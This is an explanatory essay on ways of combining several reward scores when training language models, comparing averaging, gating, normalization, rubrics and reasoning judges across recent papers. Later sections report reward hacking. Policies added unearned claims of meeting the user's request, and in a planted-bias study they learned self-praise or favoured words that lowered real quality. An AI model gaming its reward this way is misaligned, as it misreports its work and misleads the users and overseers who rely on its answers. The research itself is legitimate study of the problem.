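Training on 160 prompts raised the quality score of a 4-billion-parameter model's answers from 0.644 to 0.704 on prompts from HelpSteer2's validation set. GPT-5.4 scored the answers in both training and evaluation, and its scores were averaged the same way, so the gain could partly reflect its biases. When Zhang and colleagues had other models score the answers, the gain of 0.060 shrank to 0.036 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.024 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each result comes from a single training run, and no people rated the answers. The team tested several parts of its method by removing them one at a time, but it kept the average in every test.

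### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights are open to the charge that they suit no prompt in particular. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024 with 8 billion parameters, was an early answer to it. ArmoRM has a gating network, an extra network that sets the weights for each prompt. The combined score becomes

$$R(x,y) = \sum_a g_a(x)\, s_a(x,y),$$

where g_a(x) is the weight of attribute a on prompt x.

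The first of the two earlier responses scored 4 for correctness and 2 for tone, and the second scored 3 and 4. For the letter to the brother, the gating network might give correctness a weight of 0.4 and tone 0.6, so the second response would win, 3.6 to 2.8. For a question about a medicine's dose, the weights might be 0.9 and 0.1. If two responses to that question had the same scores as these, the first would win, 3.8 to 3.1. Developers can still read both the scores and the weights, so they can see why a response won.

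The algebra that reduced fixed weights to a single output no longer applies across prompts, because the weights now change with the prompt x. This also makes scores harder to compare between prompts. A combined score of 3 might mean a mostly accurate response on one prompt and a mostly kind one on another, which weakens one of the original arguments for regression. The gating network also has to learn its weights from data, so the trade-offs between qualities depend on that data instead of being set directly by the developers.

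ArmoRM did well for its size, scoring 90.8 in the RewardBench results that Wang and colleagues list, ahead of their own 70-billion-parameter model at 88.8. Its lead came mainly from mathematics and coding, where it scored 97.3 to the larger model's 90.7. On Chat-Hard, it trailed by 76.8 to 80.3. The two models also learned from different data, with ArmoRM's coming partly from GPT-4, so we can't tell from these scores whether the gating network itself helped.

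## The case for combining the scores in other ways

Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, and the policy writes two responses. Response A is clear and reassuring but gets the dose wrong, and the reward model gives it 4 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness and 4 for coherence. Response B is plainer but sound, and gets 3 for each. Both average 3.0, so training rewards them equally even though A gives the wrong dose.

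Other ways of combining the same scores favour B:

| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| HelpSteer2's weights | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Geometric mean | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Minimum | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so one very low score pulls down the result. The minimum uses only the lowest score.

In an average, high scores on some qualities compensate for a low score on another. Weights change how many points this takes but don't prevent it. Under HelpSteer2's weights, about 1.2 extra points of helpfulness make up for a lost point of correctness. If response A's correctness rose from 1 to 2, A would beat B with a weighted total of 6.0. A would also overtake B on the geometric mean, 3.2 to 3.0. The minimum would be the only method that still ranks B higher.

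Responses as lopsided as A may be rare at the start of training, since helpfulness and correctness tend to be correlated. But if fluency is easier for the policy to improve than accuracy, improving fluency will raise the average faster.

### What a weighted sum cannot reach

Suppose a reward model scores only helpfulness and correctness, and the policy can write three responses to some prompt. Their helpfulness and correctness scores are 4 and 1, 1 and 4, and 2.3 and 2.3. Each is an efficient trade-off, because switching to another response always lowers one of the scores. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on correctness, the totals are 1 + 3w, 4 − 3w and 2.3. Both lopsided responses total 2.5 at equal weights, and one of them totals more at any other weights, so the balanced response never has the highest total.

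On a graph of the two scores, the balanced response lies below the straight line that joins the other two, so the frontier of efficient trade-offs bends inward (it is non-convex). No choice of weights can select a point inside such a bend. Both the minimum and the geometric mean select the balanced response. The minimum is 2.3 for the balanced response and 1 for the other two, and the geometric mean is 2.3 for the balanced response and 2 for the other two.

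The objection to weighted sums depends on wanting each response to be acceptable. Defenders of averaging can reply that a policy is a probability distribution, so it can write each lopsided response half the time and average 2.5 on both scores, which is better than 2.3. Mixing responses this way fills in any inward bend, so a weighted sum loses little if the policy's average scores are what matter. But each user reads only one response, and under this mixture every user gets one with a score of 1.

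### Adding log-probabilities

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) keeps the sum but changes the scores that go into it. The paper defines a response as good on some quality if people would prefer it, on that quality, to a chosen reference response. The aim is for the policy to favour responses likely to be good on every quality at once.

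Their derivation starts from a known result about the KL-penalized objective. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential of its reward u:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(u(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Set β to 1 and let u be the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. The exponential then turns u back into that probability, and the policy becomes the starting model restricted, in effect, to good responses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of beating the reference is σ(r − r_ref). If the judgements of each quality are independent, given the prompt and the response, the probability of being good on all of them is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

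$$u(x,y) = \sum_a \log \sigma\big(r_a(x,y) - r_a^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Subtracting the reference score also removes the Bradley–Terry offset, which would otherwise matter here because the slope of the log-sigmoid curve changes with the score.

In their example, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities. Another has a 99% chance on one and a 45% chance on the other. The raw scores, relative to the reference, add up to 4.39 for both responses, so a plain sum ranks them equally. The probabilities multiply to 0.81 for the first and 0.45 for the second, so with β at 1 the new reward favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

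If, for illustration, we treat the two medicine responses' ratings as Bradley–Terry scores and set every reference at 2.5, the same formula gives response A −2.10 and response B a higher score of −1.42. The curve is steep below the reference and nearly flat far above it, so a small improvement in A's correctness would raise its score about 4.5 times as much as the same improvement in its helpfulness.

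This flattening also matters when there is only one score. If two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, training on the raw reward with β at 1 raises the probability of the slightly better one relative to the other tenfold, even though the reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably. Training on the transformed reward raises it by about 1%.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which consist of conversations with an assistant. They trained a small reward model for each quality and used PPO to train a small PaLM 2 policy. For harmlessness, the reference responses were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, the reference was roughly the 85th percentile of the scores of the starting model's own responses to the prompt.

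The transformed sum beat the plain sum at every KL strength tested. Policies trained on the plain sum usually did badly on one of the two qualities, and they got worse when they moved far from the starting model. The evaluators were models that training had not optimized against, but one was a larger reward model fitted to the same preference data, so it may share some of the smaller models' biases.

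### Thresholds and gates

Another approach is to stop rewarding a score once it is high enough. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, give each reward model a target and let the weights change during training. The usual way to write such a problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; -\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sum_a \lambda_a\big(\mathbb{E}[s_a] - \theta_a\big),$$

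where θ_a is the target for score a and λ_a is its current weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. A weight rises while its score is below target and falls towards zero while the score is above it.

Suppose all three targets are 3, all three weights start at 1, and each update adds a tenth of each score's shortfall to its weight. If the policy mostly writes responses like A, the correctness weight grows by about 0.2 per update and the other two shrink by about 0.1 each. After five updates the weights are about 0.5, 2 and 0.5. Response A then totals about 6 and B about 9, so training strongly pushes the policy toward responses like B.

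The targets apply to averages over many responses, so high scores on some responses can still make up for low scores on others. Three responses with a correctness of 4 and one with a correctness of 0 average 3, which meets the target even if the response that scored 0 was the one about the medicine.

Finding the targets takes extra work. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how the researchers found a target for one learned reward model. They trained PPO policies to maximize the reward with no KL penalty and used a separate evaluator to see where quality stopped rising with reward. They repeated this several times and kept the most cautious value. Moskovitz and colleagues also propose a search that adjusts the targets within a single run, which avoids repeated training but still needs an independent measure of quality.

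A gate is stricter than a target, because it applies to every response. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, use one in a method from Meta called HERO. A program first sorts the responses to a mathematics problem into correct and incorrect. The reward model then ranks responses only within each group. Its scores are rescaled so that the lowest in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and the reward is

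$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\delta_0 + 2\delta_0\, q & \text{if the program rejects the answer} \\ 1 - \delta_1 + 2\delta_1\, q & \text{if the program accepts it,} \end{cases}$$

where q is the rescaled score and δ₀ and δ₁ set the width of each range.

Suppose both widths are 0.05. Two accepted responses with reward-model scores of 5 and 1 get 1.05 and 0.95. Two rejected responses with scores of 6 and 0 get 0.05 and −0.05. The response with a 6 ends up far below both accepted ones, even though the reward model scored it highest. If the program rejects every response, the reward model still ranks them, whereas pass-or-fail rewards would give GRPO nothing to learn from.

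Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. On two test sets whose answers are hard to check with rules, HERO averaged 66.3, against 57.1 for training with the program alone and 54.6 for training with the reward model alone. When the training problems were also hard to check, HERO's lead over the better of the other two methods shrank to 2.3 points. The team attributes this to the program accepting so few answers.

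HERO depends heavily on the program. On one set of difficult problems, the best checker accepted 68% of the correct responses and none of the wrong ones. The reward model with a low cutoff accepted 92% of the correct responses, but about a third of everything it accepted was wrong. Even the hard-to-check test problems have reference answers, which GPT-4o used to grade the responses. The letter to the brother has no reference answer, so HERO would have nothing to sort the responses by.

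### Normalizing each score before adding

Information can also be lost when the training algorithm turns rewards into advantages. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows how this happens in GRPO. With two responses to a prompt and two pass-or-fail rewards, the totals are 1 and 0 if the better response passes one check and the other passes none. If the better response passes both checks, the totals are 2 and 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the totals, which doubles when the gap doubles, so the advantages are 0.71 and −0.71 whether the better response passes one check or both.

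GDPO normalizes each reward within the group first, and only then adds them:

$$A_i = \sum_a w_a\,\frac{s_{i,a} - \text{mean}(s_{1,a},\dots,s_{G,a})}{\text{std}(s_{1,a},\dots,s_{G,a})}$$

The response that passes one check still gets 0.71, but the one that passes both now gets 1.41. A final step rescales the advantages over the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

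Another of the paper's examples is wrong. Three responses each pass exactly one of two checks, so their totals are all 1 and GRPO gives them zero advantage. Liu, Dong and colleagues write that GDPO would give them non-zero advantages. The normalized values for each check are non-zero, but a response that passes one check fails the other, so the two sets of values are exact opposites and cancel when GDPO adds them with equal weights. GDPO preserves more distinctions between totals, but it still lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another.

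GDPO does worse than the plain average on the two medicine responses. If the group contains only A and B, the plain average gives both an advantage of zero, because A's one-point leads on helpfulness and coherence cancel its two-point deficit on correctness. GDPO's normalization makes all three gaps the same size, so A's lead on two of the three qualities gives it an advantage of 0.71, while B gets −0.71.

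In larger groups, the outcome depends on how much each score varies. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation on the prompt, so a score that barely varies gets a large weight. Suppose two of four responses score 3 for correctness and 3.6 for coherence, and the other two score 1 and 3.7. After normalization, the 0.1-point difference in coherence cancels the 2-point difference in correctness. This is a concern for HelpSteer-style scores, because coherence is nearly always high and annotators agreed on it least.

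Liu, Dong and colleagues usually got better results with GDPO than with GRPO. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and one for the right format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, against 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. They also tried the seemingly simpler solution of leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but the model trained that way never learned the format.

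In a mathematics experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was rewarded for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. Before training, it solved 29.8% of the problems from AIME, a difficult competition, and went over the limit 91.5% of the time. Training with GRPO cut the share of responses over the limit to 10.8%, but accuracy dropped to 23.1%. GDPO cut that share to 6.5% and left accuracy almost unchanged at 29.4%.

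Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *Two is better than one*. They trained models without reference answers, rewarding both agreement among a policy's own answers and the policy's confidence. These rewards have very different scales, so when they combined them before normalizing, confidence dominated the updates by roughly a factor of ten and accuracy fell. Normalizing each reward first solved the scale problem, but without additional regularization the policy still degenerated after about 240 steps.

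Models trained with GRPO or GDPO tended to improve on the easier reward first, whatever its weight. For a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often responses went over the limit. Making the easier reward conditional on the harder one worked better, so that a response earned credit for staying within the length limit only if its answer was correct. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

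One could use the same kind of gate for open-ended responses, counting helpfulness and coherence only if correctness is at least 2. Response A would then total 1 and B would total 9. But a learned correctness score is an estimate, and a response that scored 4 on both helpfulness and coherence would lose those 8 points if the estimate fell from 2.0 to 1.9.

### Rewards that rarely vary and rewards that overlap

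A reward can still lose its influence on training under GDPO. A pass-or-fail reward doesn't distinguish between responses when every response in a group passes or every one fails. With 16 responses per prompt, almost every group contains both passes and failures when the pass rate is 50%, but only 15% of groups do when it is 99%.

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, correct for this with a method called DARA. They measure a reward's contribution by adding up its squared advantages over the batch. Under GDPO, every group in which the reward varies contributes the same amount, so the total is proportional to the share of such groups, π_a. Because the advantages are squared, equalizing the totals takes a square root:

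$$w_a = \min\!\left(w_{\max},\; \sqrt{\pi_{\max}/\pi_a}\right)$$

Here π_max is the largest share among the rewards, and w_max is a cap, set at 5 for mathematics. A reward that varies in 15% of groups gets a weight of about 2.6 if another reward varies in all of them. One version of DARA applies the extra weight to both positive and negative advantages, and another applies it only to positive ones.

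DARA mostly makes training faster. In tool calling, the format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps with DARA, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. In mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model took 50 steps to get 99% of its responses within the length limit with the symmetric version of DARA, compared with 142 for GDPO. The symmetric version was less accurate at step 50, averaging 56.0% against GDPO's 57.5%. The version that boosts only positive advantages averaged 58.3%, but more of its responses were too long (3.7%, compared with 1.1% for the symmetric version). On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, plain GRPO had a larger share of responses that were both correct and short enough at step 50 than either version of DARA.

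DARA probably wouldn't change much for a regression reward model. Its scores have several decimal places and almost never tie, so every reward would vary in nearly every group and all the weights would stay close to 1. A judge model that gives whole numbers could produce ties, most often on coherence, and DARA would then put extra weight on coherence.

Olaleye and colleagues address a different problem, which is that adding correlated rewards counts their shared part more than once. Suppose helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.8, coherence is uncorrelated with both, and each has a weight of 1. The total of the normalized scores then has a covariance of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 with helpfulness and with correctness, but only 1 with coherence. Although the weights are equal, the total favours whatever helpfulness and correctness have in common.

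Their method, WAS-PO, first converts the normalized rewards into uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to its original reward, and applies the weights to those:

$$A_i = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\hat{\mathbf{A}}_i$$

The vector Â_i holds the normalized rewards of response i, and Σ is their correlation matrix. Statisticians call this operation whitening. Whether whitening corrects an error depends on what the weights mean. If developers want to maximize the weighted total of the original scores, they don't need to correct for the correlation, as Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge.

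Whitening can also go badly wrong. With two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, the method starts to penalize the second reward once the correlation exceeds

$$\rho^* = \frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

With weights of 1 and 0.3, the smaller weight becomes negative in practice when the correlation between the two rewards exceeds 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, WAS-PO actually applies weights of 2.94 and −2.01. The team saw this happen when they trained a model on school mathematics with a weight of 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 for stating it in the requested format. The format reward counted only for correct answers, so the two rewards were almost identical at first. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 over the run while accuracy kept rising, because the policy had learned to give correct answers in the wrong format.

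The thresholds are higher for HelpSteer2's weights. When applied to two scores at a time, the formula gives thresholds of 0.98 for helpfulness and correctness and 0.85 for correctness and coherence. Two equally weighted scores never reverse. Olaleye and colleagues did not test whether reward models trained on overlapping data are correlated strongly enough to cause a reversal, but they advise merging near-duplicate rewards or leaving them unwhitened.

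The rest of their results are weak, as they acknowledge. With three tool-calling rewards, WAS-PO achieved 3.8% more training reward than GDPO in seven paired runs, but its accuracy on new prompts was 0.438, compared with 0.446 for GDPO, a difference small enough to be noise. With four rewards, its accuracy was about 0.03 below GDPO's. WAS-PO also normalizes over the whole batch instead of within each prompt, so even the gain in training reward may not come from the whitening. GRPO, which both newer methods are supposed to improve on, matched or beat GDPO on new prompts with two rewards and with four.

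### The averagers' reply

One argument for a plain average is that every alternative adds settings. The log-sigmoid method needs a reference score for each quality, constrained training needs targets, and DARA needs a cap. HERO needs widths for its ranges, and the best width varied with the data. When the training problems were easy to check, widening the ranges from 0.05 to 0.1 lowered the score on one test set of hard-to-check problems from 73.2 to 69.8. When the training problems were mixed, the same change raised the score from 68.8 to 71.4. Choosing such settings requires a trusted measure of quality, and a team that has one could use it to choose better weights for an average.

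The minimum follows whichever score has the largest downward error. If a response deserves 3 on every quality and the reward model underrates its coherence by one point, the average falls by a third of a point but the minimum falls by a full point. The minimum also gives the same result, 1, for a clear wrong answer that scores 4, 1 and 4 as for a muddled one that scores 1, 1 and 1, so it doesn't reward the policy for becoming clearer. The geometric mean does distinguish them, but a single 0 makes it 0 regardless of the other scores, and a regression model may predict slightly negative scores, which don't work in a geometric mean.

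*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) provides some evidence for this kind of caution in a related setting. The paper covers conservative ways of combining several reward models, such as using the lowest score among them. With PPO, this always reduced overoptimization and did better than a single reward model. But those models all estimated the same overall quality, so a low score from one suggested that the others might be wrong. Coherence and correctness are different qualities, so a low coherence score doesn't suggest that the correctness score is wrong. Zheng and colleagues mention a recent method, RVPO, that applies a softened minimum to separate rewards, which is closer to what critics of averaging want.

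The averagers' best argument is probably that hardly anyone has tested these methods on the kind of scores in question:

| Work | Rewards in its tests |
|---|---|
| Wang, Nagpal and colleagues | Learned helpfulness and harmlessness scores for conversations |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | Several rule-based rewards, as the 2025 follow-up describes them |
| Tao and colleagues | A program's verdict and one learned score, for mathematics |
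| Liu, Dong and colleagues | Rule checks on tool calls, mathematics and code |
| Joarder and colleagues | The policy's agreement with itself and its confidence, for mathematics and code |
| Zheng and colleagues | Rule checks on tool calls and mathematics |
| Olaleye and colleagues | Rule checks on tool calls and mathematics |

Among these works, only the log-sigmoid experiment combined several learned scores of open-ended text, though Olaleye and colleagues also mention that Meta's Llama 2 (2023) combined learned helpfulness and safety scores with a threshold rule. Helpfulness and harmlessness clearly conflict, since refusing a dangerous request is harmless but unhelpful. Correctness and coherence seldom conflict like that, so the gain from log-sigmoid scores may be smaller for them. A direct test would be to train several policies from the same helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores,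 changing only the rule that combines them, and have people compare the responses, but none of these works includes one.

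## The case for written criteria and reasoning judges

Changing the rule that combines the scores doesn't make the scores more accurate. People who favour written criteria think inaccurate scores are the bigger problem, especially scores for correctness. For example, when a reward model scores an answer about a child's medicine, it usually has no reference answer to use for comparison, so its correctness score is a guess based on how annotators rated similar-looking responses.

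A reference answer can make a judge more accurate. In *RLLM*, a paper from Meta, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained one model to judge answers to difficult mathematics problems without a reference answer, and another to judge them with one. The judge without references was right 81% of the time, and the judge with them 92%.

A rubric replaces a general question, such as whether the medicine answer is correct, with smaller ones. For that answer, the questions might be whether it bases the dose on the child's weight and whether it tells the parent to check the strength printed on the bottle. For the letter to the brother, they might be whether the draft mentions the six years of silence and whether it avoids blaming him. A judge model can answer each question yes or no by reading the response, and developers can read the list to see what earns a reward.

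### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this at Scale AI in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They collected about 20,000 medical prompts and as many science prompts. For each prompt, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. The model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid), and each label had a fixed weight.

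One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man in the first four hours to treat severe acid build-up in his blood. The reference answer calculates that full correction would take 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but recommends only about 150 mEq at first because correcting too fast is dangerous. The table applies a shortened version of the prompt's rubric to two invented responses. One shows its arithmetic and recommends the full 780 mEq. The other recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but leaves out the arithmetic.

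| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Safe dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 1.0 (essential) | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 (essential) | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 0.7 (important) | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 (important) | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 (important) | Yes | No |
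| Interprets the base deficit, a measure of the acid build-up | 0.3 (optional) | Yes | No |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 (pitfall) | No | Yes |

The reward is the weight of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the total weight:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c_j is 1 if the judge marks criterion j as met, and 0 otherwise. The weights add up to 5.3, so the full-dose response scores 2.0/5.3, or 0.38, and the safe one scores 2.6/5.3, or 0.49.

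Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge instead reads the whole rubric with its labels and gives the response a single grade from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose numerical weights. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained other policies on grades the same judge gave without a rubric.

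The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than grading without a rubric or reference on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, it scored up to 7% higher. (Both are relative gains.) A smaller experiment, which trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, shows where the improvement came from:

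| What the judge used to give its grade | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone produced a gain of 7.8 points. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed grading against a reference, but the difference was only 0.3 points. For a request like the letter, which has no reference answer, the relevant comparison is between 23.9% and 32.0%, which is still a large gain.

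They also tried using the same general criteria for every prompt, such as whether the response is concise and contains correct information. This did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt. It is probably their most relevant result for anyone who averages scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, since those are general criteria too. But the judge in this test was a general-purpose language model, and a reward model trained on thousands of human ratings might apply general criteria better.

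The HealthBench gains may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o-mini graded the responses in both training and evaluation. The GPQA gain doesn't have this problem, since those questions have correct answers to check against.

### Principles from human comments

*RLBFF*, from NVIDIA, gets its criteria from human feedback in HelpSteer3-Feedback, a dataset of 40,821 prompts with two responses each. Up to three annotators per response each wrote a paragraph of feedback. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, turns this feedback into principles with yes-or-no verdicts. For example, if an annotator complains that some code has no inline comments, the result is "includes inline comments: no". The model must also quote the words that support each verdict.

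Wang, Zeng and colleagues then cut the 1.2 million principles the model had extracted to about 100,000. They removed principles whose quotation didn't match the annotator's comment, and the 13.8% that the model marked as partly fulfilled. They also removed "helpfulness", because it describes overall quality. Finally, they kept a principle only if every other annotator of the response had made a similar point, which they checked by comparing numerical representations of the principles' meanings. In a small check with three volunteers, the majority agreed with the extracted principle and verdict in 88.9% of cases.

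The resulting reward model reads a prompt, a response and one principle, and predicts whether the response satisfies the principle. It did better than Bradley–Terry models trained on matched data, with a top score of 86.2% on RM-Bench. Developers can also choose a different principle for each use, which an ordinary preference reward model doesn't allow. A Qwen3-32B policy trained with this reward model matched or beat OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on three chat benchmarks.

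This is weaker evidence for concrete criteria than it appears. More than half of the principles are single words, and the most common words in them are clarity, accuracy and relevance. Without a reference answer, a model judging whether a response is accurate is guessing, much like a model scoring correctness from 0 to 4. The improvement may come largely from the strict filtering, which kept only points that annotators agreed on.

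### Judges that reason before scoring

Another approach has the judge write its own criteria and reasoning before it gives a score. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this for creative writing at Alibaba. Its judge reads two responses to the same prompt, writes principles that suit that prompt, compares the responses against them and gives each a score from 0 to 10.

To train the judge, they first fine-tuned Qwen3-32B-Base on 1,000 example judgements by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 60% of the time, Claude gave the higher score to whichever response came first, so the team kept a pair only if, in both orders, Claude picked the response that people preferred. They then trained the judge by reinforcement learning on human preferences, rewarding it when it scored the preferred response higher. The reward was smaller if the lead was under two points, which pushed the judge to separate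 close pairs more clearly.

To train the policy, the algorithm picks one of the policy's responses to each prompt at random and compares the others with it. A response gets an advantage of 1 if it beats the random pick and −1 if it doesn't. This removes the need for a reference answer or a common scale, but it makes the advantage depend partly on luck, since a middling response would get 1 against a poor pick and −1 against a good one.

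Jia and colleagues found that policies trained with ordinary reward models for creative writing often added long explanations of how well they had met the user's request, even when they hadn't. They report that their new policy, trained with a reasoning judge, kept improving and was much more resistant to this kind of reward hacking. But the policy they compared it with, trained with an ordinary reward model, also used a different algorithm, GRPO, so the reasoning judge may not explain the whole difference. The scores they plot to show this difference also come from a reward model.

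Whitehouse and colleagues address a different weakness: a judge may be poor at assessing the policy it is training. They had a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, write responses to mathematics problems, which a larger model labelled as right or wrong. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge to reproduce these labels. When this judge provided the reward, without reference answers, the policy's average on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2% to 43.4%. The same judge without the extra training raised it to 41.9%, and the Skywork reward model raised it to 36.0%. Training the judge on other models' responses did not improve the policy. However, the judge was trained on responses the policy wrote before its own training, so it could still become less accurate as the policy changed.

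They did not use this trained judge for open-ended requests. There, an untrained copy of Qwen3-1.7B compared pairs of the policy's responses and gave each a score from 0 to 10. The policy trained on 1,000 prompts from real users, with these results:

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard 2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard 2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
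| Athene reward model, 8 billion parameters | 38.0 | 4.3 | 15.8 |
| Skywork reward model, 8 billion parameters | 43.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as a reasoning judge | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |

It is impressive that such a small judge performed about as well as reward models several times its size. But its lead over Skywork on AlpacaEval was under a point, and Athene did slightly better on creative writing. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 graded these benchmarks, and they may favor the same kinds of responses as another language model acting as judge. The method also requires a lot of compute, since comparing all pairs of eight responses in both orders takes 56 written judgements per prompt.

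NVIDIA, Alibaba and Meta all train their own language models, so developers are interested in these methods. Most of the experiments used open Qwen models, though Alibaba's team also applied its method to an in-house model, Writing-R1. The experiments don't show how the companies train the assistants they offer to the public.

### The question of weights returns

The rubric formula is a weighted average of scores on specific criteria instead of general qualities. Someone still has to decide how much each criterion counts, and high marks on some criteria can make up for a serious failure on another. With the weights in *Rubrics as Rewards*, an important criterion and an optional one together count as much as an essential one (0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0).

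Among later methods, *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses weights set in advance, while *MatrixReward* (2026) has a language model write three to five criteria for each prompt and assign each a weight.

The exact weights of the criteria may not matter much. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels marking each criterion as essential or optional, the HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so which criteria the rubric covers seems to matter more than how it weights them.

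Their best results overall came from implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the rubric and then gives one grade. This is close to the single overall judgement that rubrics were supposed to replace, but the judge has a list of what to look for. The Skywork team saw a similar effect with human annotators, whose choices made better training data when they had notes on the qualities that mattered.

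### Planting a bias in the judge

Judge models also have biases, and training may exploit them just as it exploits those of ordinary reward models. This is hard to study in a normal training run, because nobody knows the true quality of the responses or which biases the judge has. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem with CHERRL, a test environment in which they planted a known bias in the reward.

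They used two judges. One graded the response against its rubric, which gave a clean score. The other only checked for a particular feature, such as praise for the response itself. The policy trained on

$$r_{\text{biased}} = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b,$$

where b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The team tracked the clean score separately, so they could see when the policy began to earn reward from the feature instead of from better responses. (The clean score may contain biases too, since it comes from a language model.)

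They trained Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and on HealthBench. For each dataset they planted four biases, one per run, in favour of certain words, expressions of good wishes, self-praise or a fixed format. They counted hacking as starting at the step when the favoured feature had become common both in responses overall and among the highest-scoring ones. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds for "common" and used the starting step that came up most often.

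| Training data | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Good wishes | Not exploited | – |
| HealthBench | None | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Good wishes | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 44.4 |
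| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Format | Not exploited | – |

The VerInstruct runs were tested on IFBench, which measures instruction-following, and the others on HealthBench. Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. All three VerInstruct policies that exploited a bias scored lower than before training. On HealthBench, the bias towards certain words wiped out about two thirds of the gain from clean training, and self-praise left the policy well below its starting score. Self-praise took the longest to appear in both datasets but did the most damage, so a long stretch of normal training doesn't guarantee that a run is safe.

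A general chat benchmark could have missed the problem. On Arena-Hard, the VerInstruct policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 scored by the policy trained without a planted bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge has some of the same preferences the policy had learned to satisfy.

How soon hacking starts seems to depend on how often a feature appears in successful responses early in training. On VerInstruct, the odds of finding the favoured words during the first 60 steps were 1.09 times as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53. Rewarding successful responses would therefore make the words slightly more common and self-praise rarer, at least at first. On HealthBench, too, features with higher ratios led to hacking sooner. This explanation is plausible but relies on only six runs.

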